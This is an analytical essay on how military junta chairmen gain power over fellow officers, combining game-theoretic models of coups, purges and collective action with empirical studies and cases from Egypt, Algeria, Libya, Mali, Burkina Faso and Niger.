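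If a fourth officer with a strength of 10 joins the three, they can use their combined strength of 12 to expel him, even though he is the strongest individual, and remain a stable group. Gehlbach and colleagues mention the suggestion that Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief, met this fate when his colleagues eliminated him after Stalin's death. Adding a fifth member with a strength of 20, representing Stalin, makes the group stable, because the others can remove Stalin only with Beria's help, and Beria knows that he would be next. The numbers were chosen afterwards to fit the story, so the case illustrates the reasoning but does not test it.

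In the three-service version, the strongest officer can increase his strength from 5 to almost 7 without giving the other two a reason to combine, because the weakest would still fear being left alone with the second-strongest. Once the strongest passes 7, he can expel both. A presidential guard that took him past 7 would look much like the forces he had added before.

### Leaders who start strong, and rivals whom sharing arms

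Officers may also have little to bargain with from the first day. Anne Meng's work on dictatorships stresses that a leader who takes office in a strong position has little need to accept rules that bind him, while a weak one may have to accept them to survive. In Boix and Svolik's terms, a ruler whose own share of power exceeds what he needs to govern does not need allies. On this view, when a chairman dominates his junta in its fifth year, observers should look at what he commanded on the day of the coup before searching for a series of hidden power grabs.

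*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023) distinguishes sharing power from dividing spoils, which helps in judging how weak a leader is. A ruler who hands out salaries, houses and ministries shares power only if the recipients could harm him if he tried to take them back. A junta member with a large budget but no troops keeps that budget for as long as the chairman allows it. Where courts and constitutions are weak, officers must rely on force to protect their gains, so the ruler can make a binding promise only to someone able to hurt him.

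That protection is dangerous for the ruler. The officer in the earlier example has a stake of 4 and a 0.78 chance of carrying out a successful coup. The chairman raises his stake to 5, hoping to make him more loyal. If the chairman does this with money, the officer needs a chance of 0.833 before a coup is worthwhile, so he is further from attempting one. If the chairman instead gives him the garrison in the capital, and this raises his chance to 0.85, a coup becomes worthwhile. But the officer knows that the money would be easier to take away next year than the garrison.

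Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, models a game between a ruler and an opposition that can only occasionally threaten revolt. The ruler can make a temporary payment, which leaves the balance of force unchanged, or share power, which guarantees the opposition a permanent minimum payoff and improves its chances in any later revolt. A peaceful deal is possible only if the opposition can credibly threaten revolt, the best deal on offer satisfies it, and the ruler prefers sharing power to fighting.

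Most earlier models assumed that the ruler would rather share power than fight, because he would lose any revolt that came at a moment of high threat. In Paine's model he has a chance of winning, so he may choose to fight. Suppose the two sides are dividing 10, fighting would destroy 2, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 4 to each, so both would prefer an equal split. But if the split requires the ruler to hand over troops, and the opposition could then use them to demand 7, he would be left with 3. The opposition, rather than the ruler, cannot make a believable promise in this case, so he fights now, while he is stronger.

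Bargaining can also fail because the ruler delays sharing power. An opposition that expects a share of power soon may accept a temporary payment today. This gives the ruler a reason to put off sharing and hope the payment is enough, which sometimes it is not. Under these conditions, neither side can predict the other's choice with certainty, and they sometimes end up in conflict even though a deal was available.

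Sharing power can endanger the ruler, as it did in Chad. A 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties and provided for a single army. Before the forces merged, the defence minister, Hissène Habré, used his own troops to attack the government, and in 1982 he won. Paine also cites research on Africa which finds that members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt coups, and succeed, more often than members of excluded groups. Some of that difference must come from opportunity, since a ruler who shares power gives others positions from which they can more easily seize the presidential palace.

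Paine's ruler decides whether to arm outsiders, whereas a junta chairman's colleagues are already armed and he must decide whether to let them keep their arms. Their troops make his promises to them believable, but also give him a motive to disarm them, even if he intends to keep the bargain.

### Where the accounts conflict

Boix and Svolik expect shared institutions to keep rulers in office, while Paine shows how sharing can bring them down. These views conflict less when we distinguish between sharing information and sharing control of soldiers. A committee that reviews the accounts gives the ruler's allies information, while a military command gives them soldiers. A military junta gives them both because its members are commanders, so findings on legislatures and on ethnic groups in African cabinets do not apply directly to juntas.

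Theorists disagree about what written rules do. Some hold that a rule helps a leader's allies mainly by letting them all know when he has broken it, so that each expects the others to act. Boix and Svolik doubt that this decides rebellions when the stakes are so high, and give more weight to who holds power and who gains from loyalty. Meng and colleagues are more open to this idea, because challengers can use an institution to coordinate a violent punishment. If they are right, a fixed end to a president's term is valuable to a junta even when it reveals nothing new about him, because every general knows on which day to object. A leader who steps down on time fits both views. Testing them against each other would require cases in which officers were equally well armed and informed but had different rules.

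Data on tenure also make it hard to distinguish Svolik's account, in which leaders gradually accumulate power, from Meng's, which stresses how strong they are at the start. If every dictator faced the same constant risk of losing office each year, a median tenure of five years would imply an average of about 7.2. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's average is 8.8, so somewhat more dictators last a very long time than constant risk would produce. Svolik's model explains this because leaders who survive the contested years become safer. But the same pattern would appear if no leader became safer and some were much stronger than others from the start.

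Following the same leader over time is more informative. The early rise in average personalism scores is consistent with leaders accumulating power, unless it comes mainly from weaker leaders dropping out. But it doesn't show whether the other officers failed to notice the leader's growing power or noticed and thought resistance too risky. Distinguishing these explanations would require evidence of what the officers believed at the time, from diaries, minutes or interrogations, and officers considering a coup have good reason to write nothing down.

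## Why officers fail to unite against a rising strongman

Officers in a junta may notice that their chairman is taking over the army and still do nothing, even when together they could stop him. They may fear that resistance would set army units against one another, they may not know who else would join, or each may hope that a colleague will take the risk. Removing one obstacle can leave the others in place. For instance, private meetings can show an officer that his colleagues share his view, but they do not help if he would rather someone else took the risk.

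### Keeping the army whole

Most professional soldiers care more about the survival and effectiveness of the army than about anything else, including who governs. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, takes this premise from earlier research on officers and uses it to build a simple game-theoretic model. The worst outcome for the army as an institution is a civil war in which one part of it fights another. Even officers who joined to get rich have some reason to fear this, since their opportunities may depend on the army's survival.

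In her game, a minority of officers wants to seize power and the majority would rather stay in barracks. The majority's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority intervenes | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Majority stays in barracks | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

The −20 stands for the punishment of failed plotters, such as discharge, court martial or execution. The majority also loses something by defeating them, because a frightened government will interfere more in promotions and postings. When both factions do the same thing, neither gains by switching alone, so the army can get stuck either in power or out of it.

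This gives an advantage to whoever moves first. Once the minority has seized the presidential palace, the radio stations and the garrisons around the capital, the majority can get 4 by joining or 3 by resisting, so it joins, even though it preferred the 5 it had before.

Geddes designed the game to explain why armies take power and give it up, but the same reasoning applies to a chairman who is gaining power over the rest of his junta. Suppose he dismisses a popular general and puts a friend in command of the capital's garrison. Most officers may dislike this, but they have to choose between accepting it and backing the general at the risk of a fight between regiments. If they put unity first, they will accept it. The chairman can usually move first because he can make appointments by order, while his opponents have to organize in secret before they can act.

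But officers' wish for unity does not always protect the leader in office. Syria before 1970 and Benin before 1972 had one coup after another, and Geddes argues that this was possible only because most of the army went along with whoever moved first each time. Geddes and colleagues note that officers can also avoid a fight by negotiating a return to barracks.

### Guessing who else will join

An officer who is prepared to risk a clash still has to guess how many units will side with him. In Geddes's game, suppose both factions must decide at the same time, and let y be the chance that the majority intervenes. Intervening is worth 5y − 20(1 − y) to the minority, and staying in barracks is worth −10y + 4(1 − y). The minority should act only if y is above 24/39, or about 62 percent. This resembles the coup threshold in the bargaining example, except that the chance now depends on what the officers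 expect one another to do.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* bases a theory of coups on this problem, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that officers mainly try to avoid ending up on the losing side, so plotters must make their victory look inevitable. They may bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to the review in Australian Outlook. As the War on the Rocks reviewer explains, he rejects the views that coups are battles, which the stronger force wins, or violent elections, which the more popular side wins.

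Singh also draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A hundred colonels may dislike the chairman, but their numbers give none of them much confidence if each thinks he is alone. The chairman can address them all at once by radio or at a parade, while his opponents have to sound out colleagues one at a time and may get false answers. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (José Kaire, 2022) points out that insiders usually learn what others really think through frequent informal contact out of the ruler's sight.

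Spain's failed coup of 1981 shows how quickly expectations can change. The plotters seized the parliament and expected the king and the rest of the army to go along. Many officers sympathized with them. But King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and other senior officers and told them he would resist. Some obeyed out of loyalty. Others, in Geddes's account, took his opposition as a sign of what their fellow officers would do, and opposed the coup to be on the same side. She thinks the coup might well have succeeded if the plotters had cut off his telephone and kept him off television.

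Loyalty can matter more than expectations, though. Singh argues that a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled what other officers heard. But it collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, calls the case an odd example for his theory. Bluffing probably works best on officers who do not care much which side wins.

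Officers' expectations of one another can also keep them passive for years. In a model by Little (2017), officers want to join a coup only if others do, and they learn from past attempts how strong the regime is. Once it has survived an early challenge, they may never try again, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay out. But the model also allows outcomes in which later coups occur even after the regime survives its first challenge.

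### Leaving the risk to someone else

Officers who trust one another completely may still fail to act. Everyone in the junta benefits if somebody stops the chairman, but only those who resist risk prison. Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose one officer's resistance is enough. Success is worth b to every officer, and resisting costs c to whoever does it. An officer who resists gets b − c for certain. If he keeps quiet, he gets b unless all the others keep quiet too. When n officers in the same position cannot agree on who should act, each keeps quiet with a probability q that makes the two choices equally good:

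q^(n−1) = c/b

The chance that nobody resists is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If resisting costs half of what it gains, the results are:

| Officers who could resist | Chance that a given officer resists | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

Adding officers makes resistance less likely, because each officer becomes less willing to act and the larger number does not make up for it. Most of this decline comes from the first few officers added. The chance that nobody resists never rises above 0.5, so by this reasoning a committee as large as Ethiopia's Derg is only slightly less likely to resist than a junta of ten.

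A coup usually needs several volunteers, which makes the problem worse. Suppose two out of five officers must resist, and each one who does bears the same burden whether or not they succeed. An officer's choice then matters only if exactly one of the other four resists. If they are all equally likely to resist, the chance of this is at most 0.42. He needs a chance of at least 0.5 to make resisting worthwhile, so nobody resists. The result is the same if three or four officers are needed. If all five are needed, nobody can leave the job to the rest, but each must be about 84 percent sure that any given colleague will resist before he acts.

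The officers could solve the problem by agreeing beforehand which two will act. Each of the two would then have reason to follow through, since dropping out would wreck the attempt. But making such an agreement is already a conspiracy, and anyone who hears of it can report it to the chairman.

In 2026 Kaire tested whether free riding of this kind happens in real dictatorships, using data on 2,515 regime-years since 1946. He measures resistance by attempted reshuffling coups, including failed ones, because he wants to know whether insiders resisted at all. If insiders leave resistance to others, the army should attempt fewer coups when the ruling party is strong, and party officials should attempt fewer when the army is strong. A year without a coup attempt may mean that insiders were free riding or that everyone was content with the leader, so his statistical model allows for both.

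Kaire's model predicts that at least one military coup attempt is more likely than not where the party has little or no power, but the probability falls almost to zero where the party is strong. Kaire also looked at heavily mechanized armies, which find it harder to stage a coup because armoured vehicles are slow and hard to use in cities. If party officials know that the army is unlikely to act, they have less reason to wait for it to do so. An increase of one standard deviation in mechanization is associated with a 12 percent rise in the likelihood of a party-led coup.

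Kaire calls the findings preliminary and admits that distrust between factions could produce the same main pattern. When the party is strong, generals may hold back because they fear it will side with the leader, rather than because they expect it to remove him. He thinks the result on armoured forces partly addresses this problem, because such forces are hard to use in a coup but don't face the same difficulty when defending a leader against his own party. Distrust would therefore not obviously explain why party officials become bolder.

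His 2022 article gives reasons for taking distrust seriously. A weak faction may stay with the dictator because it expects a stronger ally to betray it after a coup, while the stronger faction knows that the dictator can buy off the weak one cheaply. Kaire therefore measures the capacity of insiders to act together as

power-sharing + cohesion × power-sharing

Cohesive insiders can be better able to challenge a leader than divided insiders who hold more power. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 1, insiders with 0.8 of power-sharing and no cohesion would score 0.8 for this ability, while those with 0.5 and full cohesion would score 1. Cohesion doesn't help insiders who have no power. North Korea's ruling party is cohesive, but its leader shares so little power that its members can hardly challenge him.

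If free riding is the main problem, a small junta should resist a strongman better than a large one, even when all its members are friends. But if distrust is the problem, reducing the number of officers will help only if those who remain trust one another. Kaire's test cannot show which explanation is right, and it compares armies with parties rather than officers within one junta.

### Egypt from 1952 to 1954

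In July 1952 a secret group called the Free Officers overthrew Egypt's King Farouk. They governed through a Revolutionary Command Council. General Mohamed Naguib became its chairman in August, and the council presented him to the public as the revolution's leader. Lieutenant Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser had done most of the planning, though few Egyptians knew it. In 1953 a decree made Abdel Hakim Amer, another council member, commander-in-chief and a major general, according to the Egyptian Presidency's *Egyptian Revolutionary Command Council*.

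By early 1954 Naguib, now also president, wanted real power. In *774.11/2–2554*, a cable to Washington, the American ambassador, Jefferson Caffery (1954), reported that Naguib had asked for the authority of an American president, including a veto over the council's decisions. When the council refused, Naguib proposed a plebiscite on the presidency and then resigned, apparently believing that his colleagues would not dare to let him go. In *774.00/2–2654*, sent a day after the first cable, Caffery (1954) added that Naguib's wife had reportedly compared him to Fawzi Selu, a figurehead president of Syria. The council accepted the resignation unanimously and announced it on February 25. So far the officers had succeeded in uniting against a chairman who wanted to overrule them, and Caffery expected no trouble from the armed forces.

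The following night, young cavalry officers demanded Naguib's return, with support from Khaled Mohieddin, a cavalryman on the council. Caffery (1954), in *774.00/2–2754*, reported that Mohieddin alerted tank units and agreed with Naguib at about one in the morning that Naguib would be president again and Mohieddin prime minister. Meanwhile, Free Officers surrounded the cavalry barracks and told the men inside of their full support for the council. When Mohieddin returned, they arrested him and 41 cavalry officers. The artillery, air force and infantry reportedly supported the council.

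Time's *EGYPT* reports that the cavalrymen summoned Nasser and argued with him for five hours, whereas in Caffery's version they sent a representative to him. *EGYPT* also describes field guns aimed at the barracks at dawn and rival troops facing each other from the rooftops.

The council seemed to have the stronger force, yet it soon restored Naguib as president, with Nasser as prime minister. Caffery (1954), in *774.00/2–2854*, concluded that the council had overestimated its support in the army and that the reaction there and among the public had forced it to give way. He now saw factions among the Free Officers and within the council. Time attributed the reversal mostly to the crowds that came out for Naguib. Neither account records what the council members said to one another, but to hold out, they would probably have had to order soldiers to fire on other soldiers while a hostile crowd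 filled the streets. They gave up their choice of president instead, which is consistent with Geddes's game. The cavalry compromised too, since Mohieddin did not become prime minister.

A month later, the same fear of division helped Nasser. Time's *Egypt Nasser v Naguib* reported that Naguib proposed to disband the council and ally himself with civilian politicians, and that the council announced its revolution would end on July 24. Air force officers then met and insisted that the council remain. Their chairman, the air force chief of staff, was not a Free Officer, which may have made their decision more persuasive. The navy followed, and then all branches of the army, beginning with the infantry. Caffery (1954), in *774.00/3–2854*, attributed this account to a source close to the council. Five cavalry officers who supported Mohieddin abstained, and their colleagues ordered them to stay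 at home. At about midnight, Naguib went to King Saud of Saudi Arabia to ask for protection.

Each declaration made it more dangerous for the next service to refuse. The unanimity may have been partly for show, and a source close to the council had reason to exaggerate it. The briefing in the CIA's *The Developments in Egypt* (1954) reported on April 1 that groups in the cavalry and artillery were still thought to oppose the council's rule. Officers can dislike a government and still declare support for it when everyone else seems to.

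Some of these officers, however, may have sincerely supported the council. Caffery (1954), in *774.00/3–3054*, noted that the council had made the return of the old political parties the public issue, rather than its quarrel with Naguib, and had used organized labour for support. An officer could prefer the council to those parties without wanting Nasser to rule alone. There is even less evidence about whether officers were free riding, because nobody recorded whether Naguib's other sympathizers were waiting for the cavalry to act for them.

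Naguib stayed on as a figurehead. Over the next few weeks, the council quietly took away the commands of most of the young officers who had threatened to revolt on his behalf and sent some of them on military missions abroad. In November it dismissed him from all his posts and left the presidency vacant. Caffery (1954), in *774.11/11–1554*, reported that the council believed he had been plotting with extremists in the Muslim Brotherhood. According to Time, two officers walked into his office without an escort to tell him he was finished, evidently not expecting anyone to fight for him. Archontology's *Egypt*, a list of the council's chairmen, shows that the post had changed hands four times in just over two years. Nasser then held it until June 1956.

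### Amer's army

Nasser had defeated Naguib, but Amer commanded the army. The encyclopedia article *Abdel Hakim Amer* attributes his control to Nasser's general policy of giving state institutions to his most loyal followers as personal fiefdoms. This arrangement can protect a ruler from the rest of the officer corps, but it also makes officers depend on their commander for their careers, and the ruler depend on him to control them.

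Amer remained in command until Israel defeated Egypt in June 1967. Al Majalla's *Did Abdel Nasser's right-hand man commit suicide, or was he killed?* reports that Amer, expecting to resign with Nasser, proposed the defence minister, Shams Badran, as the next president. Nasser named somebody else in his resignation speech, then withdrew his resignation after huge demonstrations and replaced Amer as commander. When Amer returned to Cairo on July 1, officers flocked to his house, and people suspected that he was planning a coup. The visits do not prove that he was, but they suggest that part of the army's loyalty had gone to Amer rather than to Nasser. Amer, a former RCC member, could therefore still look like a threat to Nasser thirteen years after Nasser had prevailed in the RCC.

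## Failed coups and other openings for a rapid takeover

The revolt on Naguib's behalf in February 1954 showed Egypt's council which officers were ready to fight it, and within weeks the council had removed most of them from their commands. Removing them a few months earlier might well have caused a revolt. A leader can't hide many of the steps that give him control of an army, so he has to take them when his colleagues are briefly unable to strike back. He may get this opening after a successful coup, after a failed one, or when a powerful colleague dies.

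### The first years after taking power

An officer who is about to lose his command may stage a coup while he still can. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had arrested Sharif and occupied the main state buildings. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks why dictators purge insiders despite this risk. Secrecy, which is important in Svolik's model, cannot fully explain this, because other insiders usually see a purge happen.

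Her explanation is a game with two periods in which the officers see everything. In the first, the leader chooses the size of a purge, c, and the officers can respond with a coup that succeeds with probability p₁. If they wait, their chance in the second period is p₂ without a purge and p₂/(1 + c) with one. The purge works only after a delay, because a dismissed general keeps his friends in the army for a while, as Musharraf did. In the second period, the leader must offer the officers at least what a coup would be worth to them. They therefore put up with a purge as long as

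p₂ / (1 + c) ≥ p₁

and the leader purges right up to this limit, unless the purge costs him more than it saves.

Suppose a coup has a 0.3 chance of success today and a 0.6 chance next year, and success is worth 0.9 to the officers. Without a purge, the leader would have to concede 0.54 to them next year. A purge that halves next year's chance reduces this to 0.27, which the officers tolerate because a coup today is also worth only 0.27. A harsher purge would make them strike at once, and so would any purge if they had already regained the strength they would otherwise have next year.

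Sudduth argues that just after a successful coup, an officer who dislikes the new leader expects few others to join a second attempt, because the coup has shown that enough armed men supported the new leader to bring down the old one. As alliances shift, the coup becomes a poorer guide to who would support the leader now.

To test this, she used news reports and histories to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 dictatorships from 1969 to 2003. She counted dismissals, replacements and demotions of officers, and of the ministers above them, as purges if the leader seemed to be removing a rival or critic. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who had come to power in a coup were more likely than other leaders to purge during roughly their first six years, and less likely to lose power to another coup during roughly their first three. Leaders who had taken office by other means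 purged least at the start, when they faced a high risk of a coup.

These purges went beyond revenge on the losing side. Sudduth excluded from her analysis officers who had fought the new leader during the coup, and the result held when she also excluded those connected with the previous government. Gaafar Nimeiry, who seized power in Sudan in 1969, soon dismissed three members of the Free Officers' group that had brought him to power. One of them, Major el Atta, then attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him and Nimeiry's side executed him.

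It is less clear that the low risk of a coup makes the purges possible. A leader who has just removed his rivals is harder to overthrow, so the purges may cause some of the early safety. Sudduth also finds that leaders purge more, and remove more senior officers, when their estimated risk of a coup is below their country's usual level. This counts against the view that leaders purge most when they are most afraid. But the estimate depends on how the leader took power and how long he has ruled, so this is not a fully separate test.

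### Surviving a coup attempt

A failed coup can give a leader a new opening many years into his rule. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin (2023) studied failed coups in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They argue that an attempt forces officers to take sides, so the leader learns whom to remove. The loyal officers also have reason to accept measures that protect the leader, even if they lose influence, because they have seen that another faction might have taken over and thrown them out. When loyal troops defeat the plotters in open fighting, everyone also learns that the leader is strong. Many coups fail through bad luck, however, and those failures are not evidence of the leader's strength.

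The personalism score rises by an average of 0.06 in a year when a leader survives a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without one. Within two years of the failed coup, the predicted score rises from 0.366 to 0.497. The study reports a sample of 139 failed coups, which is the count in one of its two datasets. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists 176 in the other, Colpus. The short-term increase appears in both datasets.

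Leaders who survive coups may differ from those who do not, and might have gained power anyway. The researchers therefore used synthetic control, which compares the survivors with a weighted average of other leaders. They chose the weights so that the average score followed the same path as the survivors' scores before the coup, and took the gap that opened afterwards as the estimated effect. They studied 23 leaders who had survived a coup and drew the comparison group from 39 who had faced a successful coup but no failed one, reasoning that chance plays a large part in whether a coup succeeds. A year after the failed coup, the gap was 0.06.

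Surviving a coup may depend less on chance than this assumes. A leader with good informers or a reliable guard is more likely to survive one and better placed to exploit it afterward. Matching on earlier scores removes only the part of that advantage that the scores capture.

The increase is strongest in the leader's control of the security forces. The appendix also estimates the effect on each indicator separately:

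| What the leader does | Effect, Powell and Thyne's data | Effect, Colpus data |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty (graded 0 to 2) | 0.160 | 0.235 |
| Purges officers | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Makes high office depend on loyalty | 0.124 | 0.099 |
| Creates a paramilitary force or guard | 0.037 (unclear) | 0.067 (weak evidence) |
| Takes control of the security apparatus | 0.098 (unclear) | 0.087 (unclear) |
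| Founds a party | 0.066 (weak evidence) | 0.072 (weak evidence) |

For a yes-or-no indicator, an effect of 0.160 means a yes is 16 percentage points more likely. Promotions are measured on a longer scale, so their larger numbers are not directly comparable. Neither indicator for the party's executive committee shows a clear effect. The firmest results all concern who holds existing posts. A leader can change that by decree within days, whereas a new guard needs recruits, weapons and training.

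The results are weaker when the researchers use all the years of each leader's rule instead of only the three before and after the coup. Most of the estimates remain positive but are not statistically significant at the usual level. In the appendix's yearly data, for instance, the effect drops from 0.07–0.08 to just under 0.05. Perhaps leaders who never face a coup reach similar scores more slowly.

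### Whether the power grab came first

Officers may attempt a coup because their leader is already taking over. In that case, some of the later rise in his score would have happened without the coup. The appendix checks for this by comparing scores one, two and three years before and after a failed coup. The comparison shows clear increases only after the coup. The predicted score falls slightly from 0.385 three years before the coup to 0.36 one year before.

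Algeria shows what such a test can miss. Colonel Houari Boumédiène seized power in 1965 and governed with a council of 26, 22 of them officers. By June 1967 the faction of Colonel Tahar Zbiri, the army commander, outnumbered Boumédiène's on the council, so he stopped convening it. On December 10 he dismissed or reassigned five members. Four days later Zbiri launched a coup, but gendarmes and air force units loyal to Boumédiène stopped Zbiri's tanks on their way to Algiers. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took over many of its duties himself. His score rose from 0.427 to 0.59.

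Boumédiène's attempt to sideline his colleagues plainly helped cause this coup, and its failure allowed him to finish sidelining them. A yearly score cannot show which of two events four days apart came first, and the study's monthly figures do not help because they only spread the yearly values over the months. The score also cannot show whether officers acted because they feared a purge that had not yet begun. The evidence that failed coups speed up personalization is therefore stronger than the evidence that they start it.

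### Gaddafi's council

Libya in 1975 may come closer to a case in which a failed coup reversed the direction of events. Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the monarchy in September 1969 and ruled through a Revolutionary Command Council of twelve officers, whose membership hardly changed for several years. Gaddafi handed the premiership to another member, Major Jallud, in 1972 and gave up his remaining administrative duties in 1974 to work on revolutionary theory. He seemed to be losing power, but he remained commander-in-chief, a post that mattered more than the ones he gave up.

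In 1975 a faction of the council and several army officers attempted a coup and failed. Gaddafi purged the council's technocrats, and its membership fell from twelve to five before it ceased to exist in 1977. The army replaced professional recruitment standards with appointments of men from his tribe, and later his family, to sensitive posts. His personalism score rose by 62 percent.

This did not end the danger from the army. In August 1980 Gaddafi needed help from East German advisers to put down a revolt by an air force unit at Tobruk. He then armed "revolutionary committees" and created several overlapping forces, including the Jamahiriyyah Guard. After another failed coup in 1993, which involved members of the previously allied Warfalla tribe, he relied on that guard alone to protect the regime. Gaddafi thus built his personal rule in several bursts over nearly two decades, each following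 an attack from inside his own forces.

### Mali since 2020

In August 2020, a group of Malian officers led by Colonel Assimi Goïta overthrew President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta. Among the other officers, Sadio Camara became defence minister and Malick Diaw became head of the transitional legislature. After a second coup in 2021, Goïta gradually strengthened his position. In *Mali's military leader is consolidating power. Why this is dangerous* (The Conversation, 2026), Ben Hammou and Hiba Naciri describe three new military units that report to the executive, a ban on political parties and a legislature that Goïta filled by decree. A constitutional change in 2025 also removed the rule that had stopped him from running for president.

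In August 2025 Malian authorities detained two generals over an alleged attempt to destabilize the country, then arrested dozens of other soldiers. They also arrested a French intelligence officer who worked at the embassy, and he received a twenty-year sentence in June 2026. The soldiers were still awaiting trial a year after the arrests, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). The Frenchman's conviction does not establish that any Malian officer planned a coup.

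On April 25, 2026, jihadists and Tuareg separatists attacked several towns at once, and a suicide bomber drove a car packed with explosives into Camara's house. According to the government's account in Blick's *Le ministre malien de la Défense tué lors d'une attaque*, Camara fought the attackers and died in hospital. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Mali's defence minister reported dead in major weekend assault* called him a central architect of Mali's turn towards Russia.

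Goïta took over the defence ministry on May 4. He made the chief of staff, Oumar Diarra, his deputy there and appointed a new chief of staff. The ministry controls the largest share of the state budget and manages relations with Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports the army. Camara had been the force's main contact. Dismissing him might have provoked a coup. After insurgents killed him, Goïta could take the ministry without that risk. He could also present the change as a wartime necessity, and it may have been one.

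Civil war does not usually help a leader in this way. In the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, personalization scores fall slightly after a civil war begins and then recover. The attack in Mali was different because it removed one of the few men with the standing to oppose Goïta.

The government also arrested soldiers it accused of links to the offensive, according to allAfrica's *Mali's Leader Assumes Defense Role After Minister Was Killed in Bombing* (2026). Hessoun's *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires* (2026) reports that Goïta, who is also supreme commander of the armed forces, met the chiefs of staff and heads of services on November 24 to review the country's security. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these officers could still stop him. Diaw still headed the legislature in October. *Le Gal Malick Diaw rend hommage à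 Sadio Camara* (2026) reports that he opened its session by declaring that "sadiolism" was still with them. This may have been ordinary mourning, or a reminder that Camara had left followers.

### Burkina Faso and Niger

Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba overthrew Burkina Faso's president in January 2022, and by Sudduth's reasoning he should then have been fairly safe. *Le venin des « Cobras » a eu raison de Damiba* (Kindo 2022) reports that a dissident branch of his own junta removed him after eight months. This single case does not refute a claim about averages, but it shows that the men who carry out a coup may turn against their leader within a year.

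Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who led this second coup, has ruled since September 2022 and has given relatives and allies strategic positions. Ben Hammou and Naciri write that he has used alleged coup plots and assassination attempts as pretexts for moving against rivals in the army. Vanguard's *Burkina issues 'terrorist' warrants for journalists, activists* (2026) reports that prosecutors announced warrants in November 2026 for about twenty people, including journalists, activists and former officers in exile, over alleged terrorism offences. AFP's *Burkina Faso junta quashes dissent in new crackdown* (2026) describes the government's record of detaining critics and sending some of them to fight at the front.

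If some of the plots are invented, they help Traoré less than a real failed coup would. He does not learn which officers would have joined, and the officers do not learn whether his troops would fight for him. But an officer who sees colleagues accused may still keep quiet.

In Niger, dissident soldiers took up arms against the junta on August 28 and 29, 2026, seizing an air base in the capital and then targeting the presidential palace and state television. The presidential guard and Africa Corps retook the base after a day of fighting, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Niger : le général Barmou, figure du putsch de 2023, limogé par Tiani* (2026). General Abdourahamane Tiani commanded the guard before he seized power in July 2023, and he reportedly governs from its compound. It is less clear whether the soldiers set out to take power. allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) describes a mutiny that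 came to look like an attempt to overthrow the junta. The government has suggested foreign involvement but offered no public proof, and France denies any part in it.

On September 11 Tiani replaced the head of the armed forces, Moussa Salaou Barmou, a member of the ruling council, with Mamane Sani Kiaou, who is close to Tiani. The rapid change of commanders fits the research on failed coups, but Africanews' *Niger : le général Tiani remanie la hiérarchie militaire après la mutinerie* (2026) notes that the government gave no reason for it. Barmou had also reportedly faced open criticism from a junior officer in 2025, so Tiani may have dismissed him for losing control of the troops rather than for being a rival.

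It is also unclear how much Tiani learned about his opponents from the mutiny. A security source quoted in Benin Web TV's *Niger* (2026) said dozens and perhaps hundreds of soldiers were under arrest, and an officer close to Tiani leads the inquiry. A week after the mutiny, other soldiers had not returned to their posts, and the government had not said which units took part.

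## Control of promotions and retirements, and Sisi's Egypt

A failed coup gives a leader reason to replace many commanders at once, but every army also replaces commanders routinely as officers reach retirement age and postings end. A leader who controls this turnover can remake the high command in a few years through steps that each look like ordinary administration.

### From a list of names to a loyal high command

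In most armies, senior officers or a promotion board propose names, the defence minister passes them on, and the head of state signs them. The Egyptian Institute for Studies, a group openly hostile to President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, reports in *An overview of Sisi’s reshuffle of top army officers (June 2021)* that Egypt's lists come out every June and December, once the president has approved them as supreme commander. They combine promotions, transfers and retirements, and an officer may have to retire because of his age, an illness or the findings of a security investigation.

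The right to approve promotions gives a leader much less power than the right to choose the candidates. Suppose a fifth of the generals eligible for promotion are loyal to the leader. If the other generals propose three names for each post, the chance that at least one is loyal is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If the leader can send the list back once for three new names, the chance rises to 74 percent. If he draws up the list himself, he can always include a loyal general.

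| The leader's powers | Loyal commanders after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from three names | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Can return the list once | 7.7 | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| Picks freely | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Picks freely, ten posts open a year | 13 | 21 | 25 |

These averages assume that vacancies arise by rule. A leader who picks freely has a majority after two years, or after one year if he also halves the length of postings.

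Retirement rules also give the leader control over which posts open. Lowering the age limit removes the oldest generals, who are often closest to him in rank, and granting extensions lets him keep the ones he trusts. One departure can also cause others, as in Chile in 1978, when most of the air force's generals left with their commander, Gustavo Leigh.

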